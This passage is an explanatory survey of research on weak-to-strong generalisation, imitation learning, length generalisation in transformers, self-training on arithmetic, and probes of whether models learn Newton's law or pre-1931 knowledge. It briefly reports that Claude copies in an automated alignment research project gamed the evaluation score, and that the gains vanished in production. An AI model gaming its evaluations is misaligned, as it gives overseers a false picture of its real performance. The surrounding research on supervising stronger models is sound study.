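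The experiments with random networks don't support the premise either. Mingard and colleagues measured how well a function's answers compress, not the length of the shortest program that could produce them. A list of perfect chess moves would probably score as very complex on their measure, although a short program could generate it given enough time. A network's preference for simple functions is therefore little reason to expect perfect planning.

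Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument about how an imitator behaves in situations like those in its data. Their reply doesn't settle what the imitator can do, because the bit count treats the limited planner as an unlimited planner plus 20 bits for the limit. A model built that way would imitate people faithfully and still contain a planner stronger than theirs. Removing the limit would make the model superhuman only if its planner worked well beyond three steps, and training on records of people who looked three steps ahead would not ensure that.

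## Whether strong models copy the mistakes of weaker teachers

Counting bits suggests that a model trained on enough human answers will learn people's consistent mistakes along with their knowledge. Researchers can test this by using a weak model in place of people. They train a stronger model only on the weak model's answers, then score both models against correct answers withheld from that training. If the stronger model scores higher, they call the result weak-to-strong generalisation.

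### GPT-4 as a student of GPT-2

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reported the first large experiment of this kind, which they ran at OpenAI. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Newer models have since far surpassed all of them. The procedure had four steps:

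1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to half of the questions. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher answer the other half.
3. Fine-tune a large model on the teacher's answers. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

If $w$ is the teacher's accuracy, $s$ the student's and $c$ the accuracy of the copy from step 4, the performance gap recovered is

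$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0%, and one that did as well as it would have with correct labels would have a PGR of 100%. In a side experiment on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right 56.6% of the time. The student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same model reached 74.9% with correct labels, so it recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%. A less accurate student can have a higher PGR, as a second one did when it reached only 60.7%. Its PGR was about 58% because it reached only 63.7% with correct labels.

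The main experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | What the models did | Gap recovered by plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Answered yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, science and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Found the best next move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
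| ChatGPT preference data | Predicted which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, rarely over 20% |

Students beat their teachers in almost every pairing, but most fell well short of what they could do when trained on correct answers. In chess, larger students of a given teacher closed a smaller share of the gap between the teacher's performance and what they could do with correct answers. Imitating very weak chess teachers even made some students worse than they were before fine-tuning. Training a series of models, each on the answers of the next smaller one, worked better in chess than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's answers. It helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all on the preference data.

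### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Let $t$ be the teacher's probability for "yes", and let $\hat s$ be 1 if the student currently leans towards yes and 0 if it leans towards no. The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha\,\hat s$$

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the student leans towards "yes", and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 = 0.85, so training strengthens the student's answer even though the teacher's probability favours "no". The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the teacher what the task is.

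With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. It also sets the dividing line so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits these benchmarks because the researchers had balanced them. The method is no longer pure imitation, since part of the training target comes from the student.

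### How copying grows with training

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain imitation should reproduce the teacher perfectly and bring the PGR down to zero. Their students showed signs of moving in that direction. On the preference data, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Since no example had been repeated when the fall began, the student must have been learning which kinds of mistake the teacher made, rather than memorising particular examples. The description-length account predicts the same order, in which the student learns the general rule first and the mistakes later.

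Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and 5 on the preference data, compared with training to the end. But finding that moment requires correct answers, which people would lack if they were teaching a model more capable than themselves.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although a larger model has more capacity to learn them. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to predict from limited data. To test this, Burns and colleagues kept the teacher's accuracy fixed and changed which answers were wrong. When the wrong answers were random, students ignored them and kept improving. When the wrong answers were on the longest questions, students learned the pattern much faster than a real teacher's mistakes.

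In the most extreme version, the question included the teacher's answer, so copying it took no skill. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Even with the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

Human teachers may be closer to this extreme than GPT-2 is, because a base model's training text contains many human misconceptions but not many of a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that a very capable model might easily become a human simulator, and that their results may be too optimistic.

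### Theories of what the student can't fit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tied the student's gain to its failure to match the teacher. Their setting has numerical answers and measures error as the average squared distance from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's after training. Under certain conditions,

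$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}$$

Suppose a shop charges 10 per item. A teacher who doesn't know this writes down totals for one, two and three items. The student can learn only rules with a fixed price per item, and the one closest to the teacher's totals is 11 per item.

| Items | Correct total | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 22 |
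| 3 | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| Mean squared error | | 8.67 | 4.67 |

The student differs from the teacher by 2 on every total, so the misfit is 4, which equals the amount by which the student's error is lower than the teacher's. The student copied the part of the teacher's error that looks like a higher price per item, but not the part that no fixed price could explain. On three items, it does worse than the teacher.

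The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student's possible rules form a surface that contains the truth, and the teacher lies off that surface. Training moves the student to the point on the surface nearest the teacher. The line from the teacher to that point meets the surface at a right angle, so the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher was. The proof requires that any mixture of two possible rules is also a possible rule, which holds if fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer of a network.

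The theory predicts that a student will fully copy its teacher when it can represent all of the teacher's answers. If the teacher had charged 11.20 per item throughout, the misfit would be zero and the student would make the same mistake. This teacher's mean squared error of 6.72 is lower than the first teacher's, but its student is less accurate than the first teacher's student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the general point that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to learn from.

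Disagreeing with the teacher helps only if the student has the better representation of the problem. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles so that the stronger model taught the weaker one, the misfit between student and teacher measured how much accuracy the student lost. When both models had little pretraining data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, so the smaller network was effectively the stronger model.

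They also tested the theory on predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, with eight different teachers for one strong model. The student with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit was the most accurate, but its error was 1.07, above the simple inequality's limit of 0.90. A fuller version of the theorem adds terms for limited data and for cases where the student can't represent the truth exactly. Choosing a student this way also requires knowing the teacher's true error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, for students that mix several strong models.

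Another explanation depends on which questions the student treats as similar. Suppose a teacher labels ten paraphrases of one film review and gets eight right. A student that gives all ten the same label will match the teacher on eight if it chooses the right label but only two if it chooses the wrong one, so imitating the teacher leads it to correct both mistakes. If the teacher gets only two right, the student learns the wrong label for all ten. This works like a majority vote, except that the votes are one teacher's answers to similar questions instead of many people's answers to the same question.

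In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan proved error limits based on this idea and tested it on real film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the two appeared equally often. The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents text by its meaning.

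| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error on reviews the teacher left unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five runs. The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones. Lang and colleagues measured how well paraphrases connect the correctly labelled reviews to the wrongly labelled ones, and found a much weaker connection among positive reviews. They also note that a student that only counts words could copy this teacher exactly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible".

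Both theories explain why the larger models in Burns and colleagues' experiments could copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Pretraining had given those models better ways of grouping questions, and a small model's mistakes may not have followed those groups. But many human mistakes do follow them. If most people hold the same misconception about a subject, they will give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question about it, and both theories predict that the student will copy that answer.

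### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later theory generally supports stopping training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that with plenty of data, the student's advantage appears early in training and further training reduces it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training and adds that the teacher must be reasonably good. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a student that stops in time learns the simpler components of the teacher's answers and is barely affected by the more complex ones.

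Theorists disagree more about how far the student can go, largely because they assume different things about the models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict that improvement levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's systematic error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that, in simplified networks, a student's error can't fall faster with more data than a perfectly tuned teacher's. If the teacher is badly tuned, though, the student's error may fall at the best possible rate even when the teacher's never approaches zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations relied on giving the student more capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated rules) or less training.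 It looks for gains without any of these, in a student that chooses from the same set of rules as its teacher.

Practical work has focused on avoiding plain imitation. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate from the teacher's internal state whether each label is right, and uses those estimates to filter the labels. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that directly imitating weaker models limits a strong student's performance and damages its general ability. It instead takes two weaker models, one better at the task than the other, and applies the difference between them to the strong model.

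The highest recent score comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a 2026 project that used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

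This shows that a weak teacher's mistakes need not hold the student back much, at least on one dataset. It is weaker evidence about what a human teacher could achieve, because the Claude copies could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, which needs correct answers to compute a PGR. According to Anthropic's technical report, the copies also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The gains vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

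### When the student is the weaker model

Weaker models can also be trained to imitate stronger ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, fine-tuned open base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. In blind comparisons, crowd workers judged about 70% of the best imitator's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

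The results were very different on tests with definite answers. The next table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers can be found in Wikipedia.

| Training on ChatGPT's replies | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |
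| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

Training on general conversations made the models' factual answers worse, while their style moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the 13-billion-parameter base model did too 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT itself. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss errors in such confident text.

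Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge from pretraining. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student didn't learn in pretraining, the student may learn to guess, because the training rewards it for stating those facts anyway. Using a larger base model improved results far more than adding imitation data.

The results from the 6,000 factual questions seem to contradict this, since training on them closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. But the models probably learned how to answer short factual questions with what they already knew, because so few answers are unlikely to contain most of the facts in the test.

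In both kinds of experiment, most of the student's ability had to come from its earlier training. GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's answers which task to do, and smaller models learned from ChatGPT's replies what a good reply looks like. Yao and colleagues even call pretraining the essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalisation.

The amount of data matters too. Gudibande and colleagues trained on less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining uses, and they say that matching ChatGPT broadly would require an imitation dataset much closer to that scale. Base models get their knowledge by imitating text, so imitation can supply ability if there is enough of it. A small set of human answers is more likely to bring out ability the student already has, which may or may not exceed that of the people who wrote the answers.

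### Had pretraining already shown the answers?

The main objection to Burns and colleagues' results is that the student had already been pretrained on examples of people doing these tasks well. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained simple science questions like those in the benchmarks, with correct answers. The student may therefore have moved from imitating GPT-2 to imitating competent people, which would make it better than its teacher but would not show that a model can go beyond the people in its data.

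Burns and colleagues raise this problem and call it pretraining leakage. Some of their other results suggest that it matters. On many benchmarks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, so the knowledge was easy to bring out. In chess, the pretraining data included only games with players rated 1800 or higher, so the students had seen far better play than their weakest teachers could produce.

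The photograph experiment was an attempt to remove the leak. Its students were pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels, so they had never seen a correct classification during pretraining. They still beat their teacher, AlexNet, by 4.1 and 7.6 points. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore doesn't require pretraining on correct answers. But the case was favourable, because photographs of the same kind of object tend to look alike, which helps a student correct scattered mistakes, and because the student was a linear classifier, too simple to fit every quirk of its teacher. People also supplied the labels that counted as correct, so the test couldn't have shown that the student was better than people.

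Charikar and colleagues' artificial tasks contain no human text, since a random network defines the correct answers. But their strong model usually learned its features from correct answers to ten related tasks, so a milder form of the same leak remains. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained only on weak players' games avoid the leak more completely, but they probably beat those players by removing scattered mistakes rather than drawing on hidden ability.

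A convincing test would need a language model whose pretraining text never shows performance above a known level, but which has learned to exceed that level from another source, such as records of measurements. Researchers could then check whether training the model on answers from people at that level brings out the extra ability. The test questions could still resemble the training questions, as they did in most of these experiments. Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones is a separate problem, because the model has to extrapolate.

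## What experiments show about ability beyond the training range

To measure extrapolation, researchers need to control the training range and know the right answers outside it. They can do both with arithmetic, for example by training a model to add numbers of up to 10 digits and then checking its answers on 20-digit numbers. In experiments up to 2023, transformers trained from scratch on addition mostly failed tests like this, even when they did well within the training range.

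### Why some rules extend to longer inputs

Length generalisation is the ability to handle longer inputs than those in the training data. One obstacle is how a transformer represents position. A transformer processes the tokens of a text in parallel, so its designers usually supply their order separately, for instance by adding a learned vector for each position. If no training text has more than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 60, so that vector is meaningless when a longer text reaches that position.

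Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, removed this obstacle by packing several problems into each training text and shifting them along, so that training used every position. Their models then handled longer inputs well on some tasks. Models trained to count from one number to another on lists of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on lists of 100. Models trained to copy strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. But models still failed at addition and at parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On both tasks, accuracy was no better than chance once the inputs were five tokens longer than any in training.

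The difference lies in what a transformer can easily do for each token it writes. It can look up earlier tokens that meet some condition and combine what it finds, but only a fixed number of times. To count, the model needs only the last number written and the number to stop at, however long the list is. To copy a string in which no symbol repeats, it can find its last written symbol in the original string and write the one that follows. If the string contains only the letters a and b, this lookup finds many matches, so the model would have to keep track of exact positions. Models failed to extend this version to longer strings.

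Zhou and colleagues made this idea precise with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. It has no loops. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

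1. A single transformer can carry out the correct rule at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program expresses that rule.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

This is close to the description-length account of inductive bias, with the descriptions written in a language that suits the architecture. A rule that is short in Python or English may be long or impossible to write in RASP-L.

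### How the format of a sum changes the result

Ordinary addition is hard for a transformer because the model writes the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. For example, 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1000, so the model has to consider the last digits before it can write the first one. It also has to match digits with the same place value, which requires arithmetic on their positions.

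Zhou and colleagues changed the format to remove both difficulties. They put matching letters in front of digits in the same place, and they had the model write the answer backwards. The sum 54 + 37 becomes "a5 b4 + a3 b7", with the answer "b1 a9". The letters let the model look up the right digits, and the digit it has just written shows whether there is a carry. Most models trained on reversed sums of more than 40 digits made no errors on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Models that had the letters but wrote the answer forwards did not extend to these sums at all, although they did extend to random ones.

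Random sums are easier because long carries are so rare. A carry passes right through a pair of digits only if they add up to 9, which happens for 10 of the 100 possible pairs. A model that looks only five digits ahead to check for a carry will therefore go wrong at any given digit about once in 100,000 times:

$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^5 = 0.00001$$

Training on random sums does very little to favor the full rule over this shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues chose the training sums so that carries of every length were equally common, models also extended forward addition to longer sums. When they trained models on examples of a single length, even counting no longer extended to longer lists.

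Writing out intermediate steps also helped when each step required only a simple operation. For parity, the model kept a running record of whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Most models trained this way on strings longer than 35 were perfect at length 50. When the task was to find the most common symbol in a string, writing out steps that would seem natural to a person made the results worse, because those steps required a more complicated RASP-L program than the original question did.

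These successes are better evidence for the conjecture than the first comparison of tasks, where "hard" meant that the researchers hadn't found a simple program, though somebody else might have. Here the researchers changed the format and saw the improvement they had predicted, which is harder to explain without the conjecture. But the conjecture only predicts behaviour. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models contain the RASP-L programs, and they didn't expect or observe perfect answers at unlimited lengths.

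Changing the architecture can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets a network repeat its computation more times on longer problems, which adds the loop that RASP-L lacks, and reports better length generalisation than the methods it compares against. A newer language, C-RASP, has improved the predictions. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), researchers can now prove whether a task is expressible in C-RASP, and expressibility closely matches whether models extend the task to longer inputs. In general, though, nobody can compute how much training on short inputs is enough. The paper proposes a computable bound to help predict which rules a model will extend in a reasonable amount of time.

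### Training a model on its own answers

A model that can reach only slightly beyond its training range can get much further if it is repeatedly trained on its own answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) started with a transformer of 14 million parameters and no encoding of position. They trained it on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. The model then answered 50,000 new sums with 17 digits. They added its answers to the training data without correcting them, trained it further, and moved on to 18 digits. The model eventually became almost perfect on sums of 100 digits, although it had been given correct answers only for sums of up to 16 digits.

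For harder tasks, the model's mistakes had to be filtered out. The table gives the results with and without a filter.

| Task | Range of the correct examples | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | Up to 16 digits | Almost perfect at 100 digits | Not needed |
| Copying a string of digits | Up to 10 digits | Perfect beyond 120 digits | Not needed |
| Ordinary addition | Up to 10 digits | Collapsed within 10 rounds | Over 98% correct up to 70 digits |
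| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 digits by 5 | 13.7% correct at 6 by 6 after 7 rounds | Almost perfect at 9 by 9 after 31 rounds |
| Shortest path through a maze | Up to 9 moves | Collapsed | Continued to work up to 30 moves |

Without a filter, errors accumulate because each round trains the model on the previous round's mistakes. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds. If each round kept 99.9% of the previous round's accuracy, the model would still be right about 92% of the time after 84 rounds. At 97%, it would be right about 8% of the time.

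Lee and colleagues found that models memorised their wrong answers. Further rounds made a model even less accurate on the 19-digit sums it had got wrong. They also added artificial mistakes to see how many a model could tolerate. Dropped or slightly altered digits did more harm than random answers, much as students of weaker teachers copied systematic mistakes more readily than random ones. A model that had been through 20 rounds tolerated more mistakes than one that had been through 5.

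Neither filter checked answers against the correct ones. One removed answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because models often failed on long problems by leaving out digits or steps. The other compared models trained from different random starting points and kept an answer only if most of them agreed on it. When multiplying five-digit numbers by six-digit numbers, five models were right 31% of the time on average. When at least four of them gave the same answer, it was right 93.3% of the time. In the mazes, this voting method worked about as well as a program that checked whether each move was allowed.

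As with the chess players, voting removes only the mistakes that the models don't share. The length filter relies on harder sums having longer answers, which isn't true of most questions people ask.

The researchers also supplied the new problems and decided how fast the difficulty should rise. A faster schedule reached 10-digit by 10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. The researchers used test scores to decide what to add next in the faster schedules, so those runs did depend on correct answers. A model that can't go even slightly beyond its range can't improve this way, as was the case for multiplication without written steps.

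### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Length is only one kind of difficulty. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty. Six reflected difficulty for people, such as the school grade a question was meant for, and the seventh was based on a model's loss. They gave pretrained language models only easy examples, either in the prompt or through training, and tested them on hard questions. The models often did as well as models trained on hard questions. Hard questions are more expensive to label, and people make more mistakes on them, so Hase and colleagues argue that it can be better to collect easy ones even if you only care about hard ones.

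This result is encouraging for supervising models on tasks that people can't check. But pretraining leakage is a problem here too. The models had probably already been trained on difficult material on the same subjects, so the hard questions may have been beyond the range of only the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data.

Later work suggests other ways that learning can carry over from easier problems to harder ones. According to Lee and colleagues, Shin and others (2024) found that one important way this happens is through questions that contain both easy and hard patterns. A weak model labels such a question using the easy pattern, and a stronger model can then learn the hard pattern from the same label. Sun and others (2024) found that a model trained to score solutions to easier maths problems could also guide training on harder ones.

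Pretraining helped in the arithmetic experiments too. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, both extended reversed addition to longer numbers faster than the small model trained from scratch, and the larger one extended it further. Llama's pretraining data may have included plenty of sums, but probably few written backwards one character at a time. So some of what the models gained from pretraining must have been more general than stored answers, though the experiment doesn't show what.

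### A model of planetary orbits

In the arithmetic experiments, the longer questions involve the same task as the shorter ones. A harder test is whether a model that predicts something well can use what it has learned to answer a different question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but Newton's theory could be used to answer other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and his colleagues wanted to know whether the model was more like Kepler or Newton.

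Their inductive bias probe fine-tunes the model many times on small artificial data sets and examines how it extrapolates from each. The simplest version uses the board game Othello. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few games with the labels of their boards. Two different series of moves can lead to the same board. If the model bases its extrapolations on the board, it should give both series the same label, whatever the labels in that data set are. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after the moves $x$ and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label that the model predicts after training on data set $D$. The probe measures two probabilities:

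$$P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

A model that gave every game the same label would score perfectly on the first measure and fail completely on the second, so the probe needs both. Vafa and colleagues scale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Their Othello transformer scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the model more inclined to extrapolate from the board. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and predicting a legal move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

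For the orbits, the state is a list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In 100 small data sets whose answers depended only on that state, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then used a program that searches for a formula to match the predictions. The correct law is

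$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws:

| Sample | Formula that best matched the model's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
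| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas don't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state gave the correct law every time. The strange formulas may not be rules that the transformer had learned, since a search for a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no simple law. But they do show that the fine-tuned model wasn't applying Newton's law.

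### Two replies about the orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted the failure and looked for its cause in the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate vector for each, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the vectors gave only a rough map of space, and a model can't work out the force without a good estimate of distance.

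They therefore gave a transformer continuous coordinates. Small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from errors. The model then predicted orbits well, but when it could see the last 100 positions, it still behaved more like Kepler. The size and shape of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from its internal state, and the force could be read less accurately.

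Limiting the model to the last two positions reversed this. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position as roughly

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. With only two positions, the model couldn't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it had to compute the pull. A linear probe could then read the force almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.9.

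The two-position model had an easier problem than the original model because the sun's mass was the same in every example. If the mass varied, two positions would reveal the planet's velocity but not how strongly the sun was pulling on it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model with Newton's law would handle unfamiliar situations much better. On the orbits they tested, though, the models with longer memories were more accurate, because a longer record reduces the effect of noise.

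Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, instead blamed the test. They repeated the experiment with a model of the same size and extracted the force in two ways, using a linear probe that left the model unchanged and the full fine-tuning from the original study. They then tested both methods on orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
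|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The model's internal state contained far more information about the force than a probe could extract from the coordinates. Fine-tuning destroyed much of it, according to Internò and colleagues, because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the model could fit the data with shortcuts and lost its record of speed and distance. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. For simulated supernovae that the original network predicted badly, fine-tuning produced fairly good answers that the network had not learned to give beforehand.

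The unchanged model hadn't fully recovered Newton's law either. Its average error was about a quarter, and the formula fitted to the probe's output contained the correct $1/r^2$ plus an extra term. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information, which was one reason Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour instead. The results are compatible if the model had acquired a rough representation of force that ordinary fine-tuning failed to bring out. Anyone who fine-tuned it in the usual way to predict forces would still have got bad answers.

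### Language models that stop at a date in the past

Brahe's journal and Kepler's ellipses suggest a similar test for language models. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and check whether it can reach discoveries that people made later. They know the right answers today, but the training data should not contain them.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their own model, talkie, as the largest such model they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They propose testing whether models like it can arrive at later inventions and ideas, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who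 asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results from these tests.

Researchers tested whether models trained on old text could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s. The models saw a few example programs in the prompt and had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on modern web text, though larger training runs slowly improved the results. All the correct programs were either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse a procedure, but it falls far short of a discovery.

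Keeping later text out is difficult because old books can have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find anachronisms and removed the documents it flagged. Even so, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A model that described a helicopter might have been trained on text about one. The chat version has an additional problem because its developers used recent Claude models to rate its replies and to help produce training conversations.

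*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One check is to question the model about each event, and a correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak. The other measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, which should increase for events after the cut-off. Talkie's developers found such an increase in a test of nearly 5,000 events, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s.

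But rising surprise is weak evidence of a clean cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested classical Chinese models on year-by-year histories. Surprise at later years also rose in models whose training text didn't stop at 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained part of the test text. Later events may be harder for a model of old text to predict because the language and subjects have changed.

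A clean model that failed to describe relativity might still have learned it, because a good imitator of writers from 1911 should answer questions about gravity as they would. A fair test would have to include prompts that call for a measurement or a working design, as in Cunningham's Venus example. Researchers could also check whether a small amount of further training gets the model to give the answer, as long as the training itself doesn't reveal it.

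### What the successful cases had in common

Extrapolation worked best where the model could repeat the same small operation and easily find the information it needed for each step. Reversed digits, matching letters and written steps made this possible in arithmetic. The two-position limit did something similar for orbits, although the evidence there concerns what the model represents, not how well it predicts unfamiliar orbits. Varied training data also helped by ruling out shortcuts such as looking only a few digits ahead. Where a model trained itself on harder problems, it needed to make either very few mistakes or mistakes that a filter could catch.

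In many of these cases, people who already knew the rule chose the bias. Reversing the digits helps because carries move from right to left, and two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. A developer who wants a model to discover an unknown rule can't tailor the format to it. Nor can the developer always identify the right design by its low training loss, since the orbit models that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that computed forces. Pretraining on a wide range of text may provide useful biases without anyone choosing them, and the Llama results give this some support.

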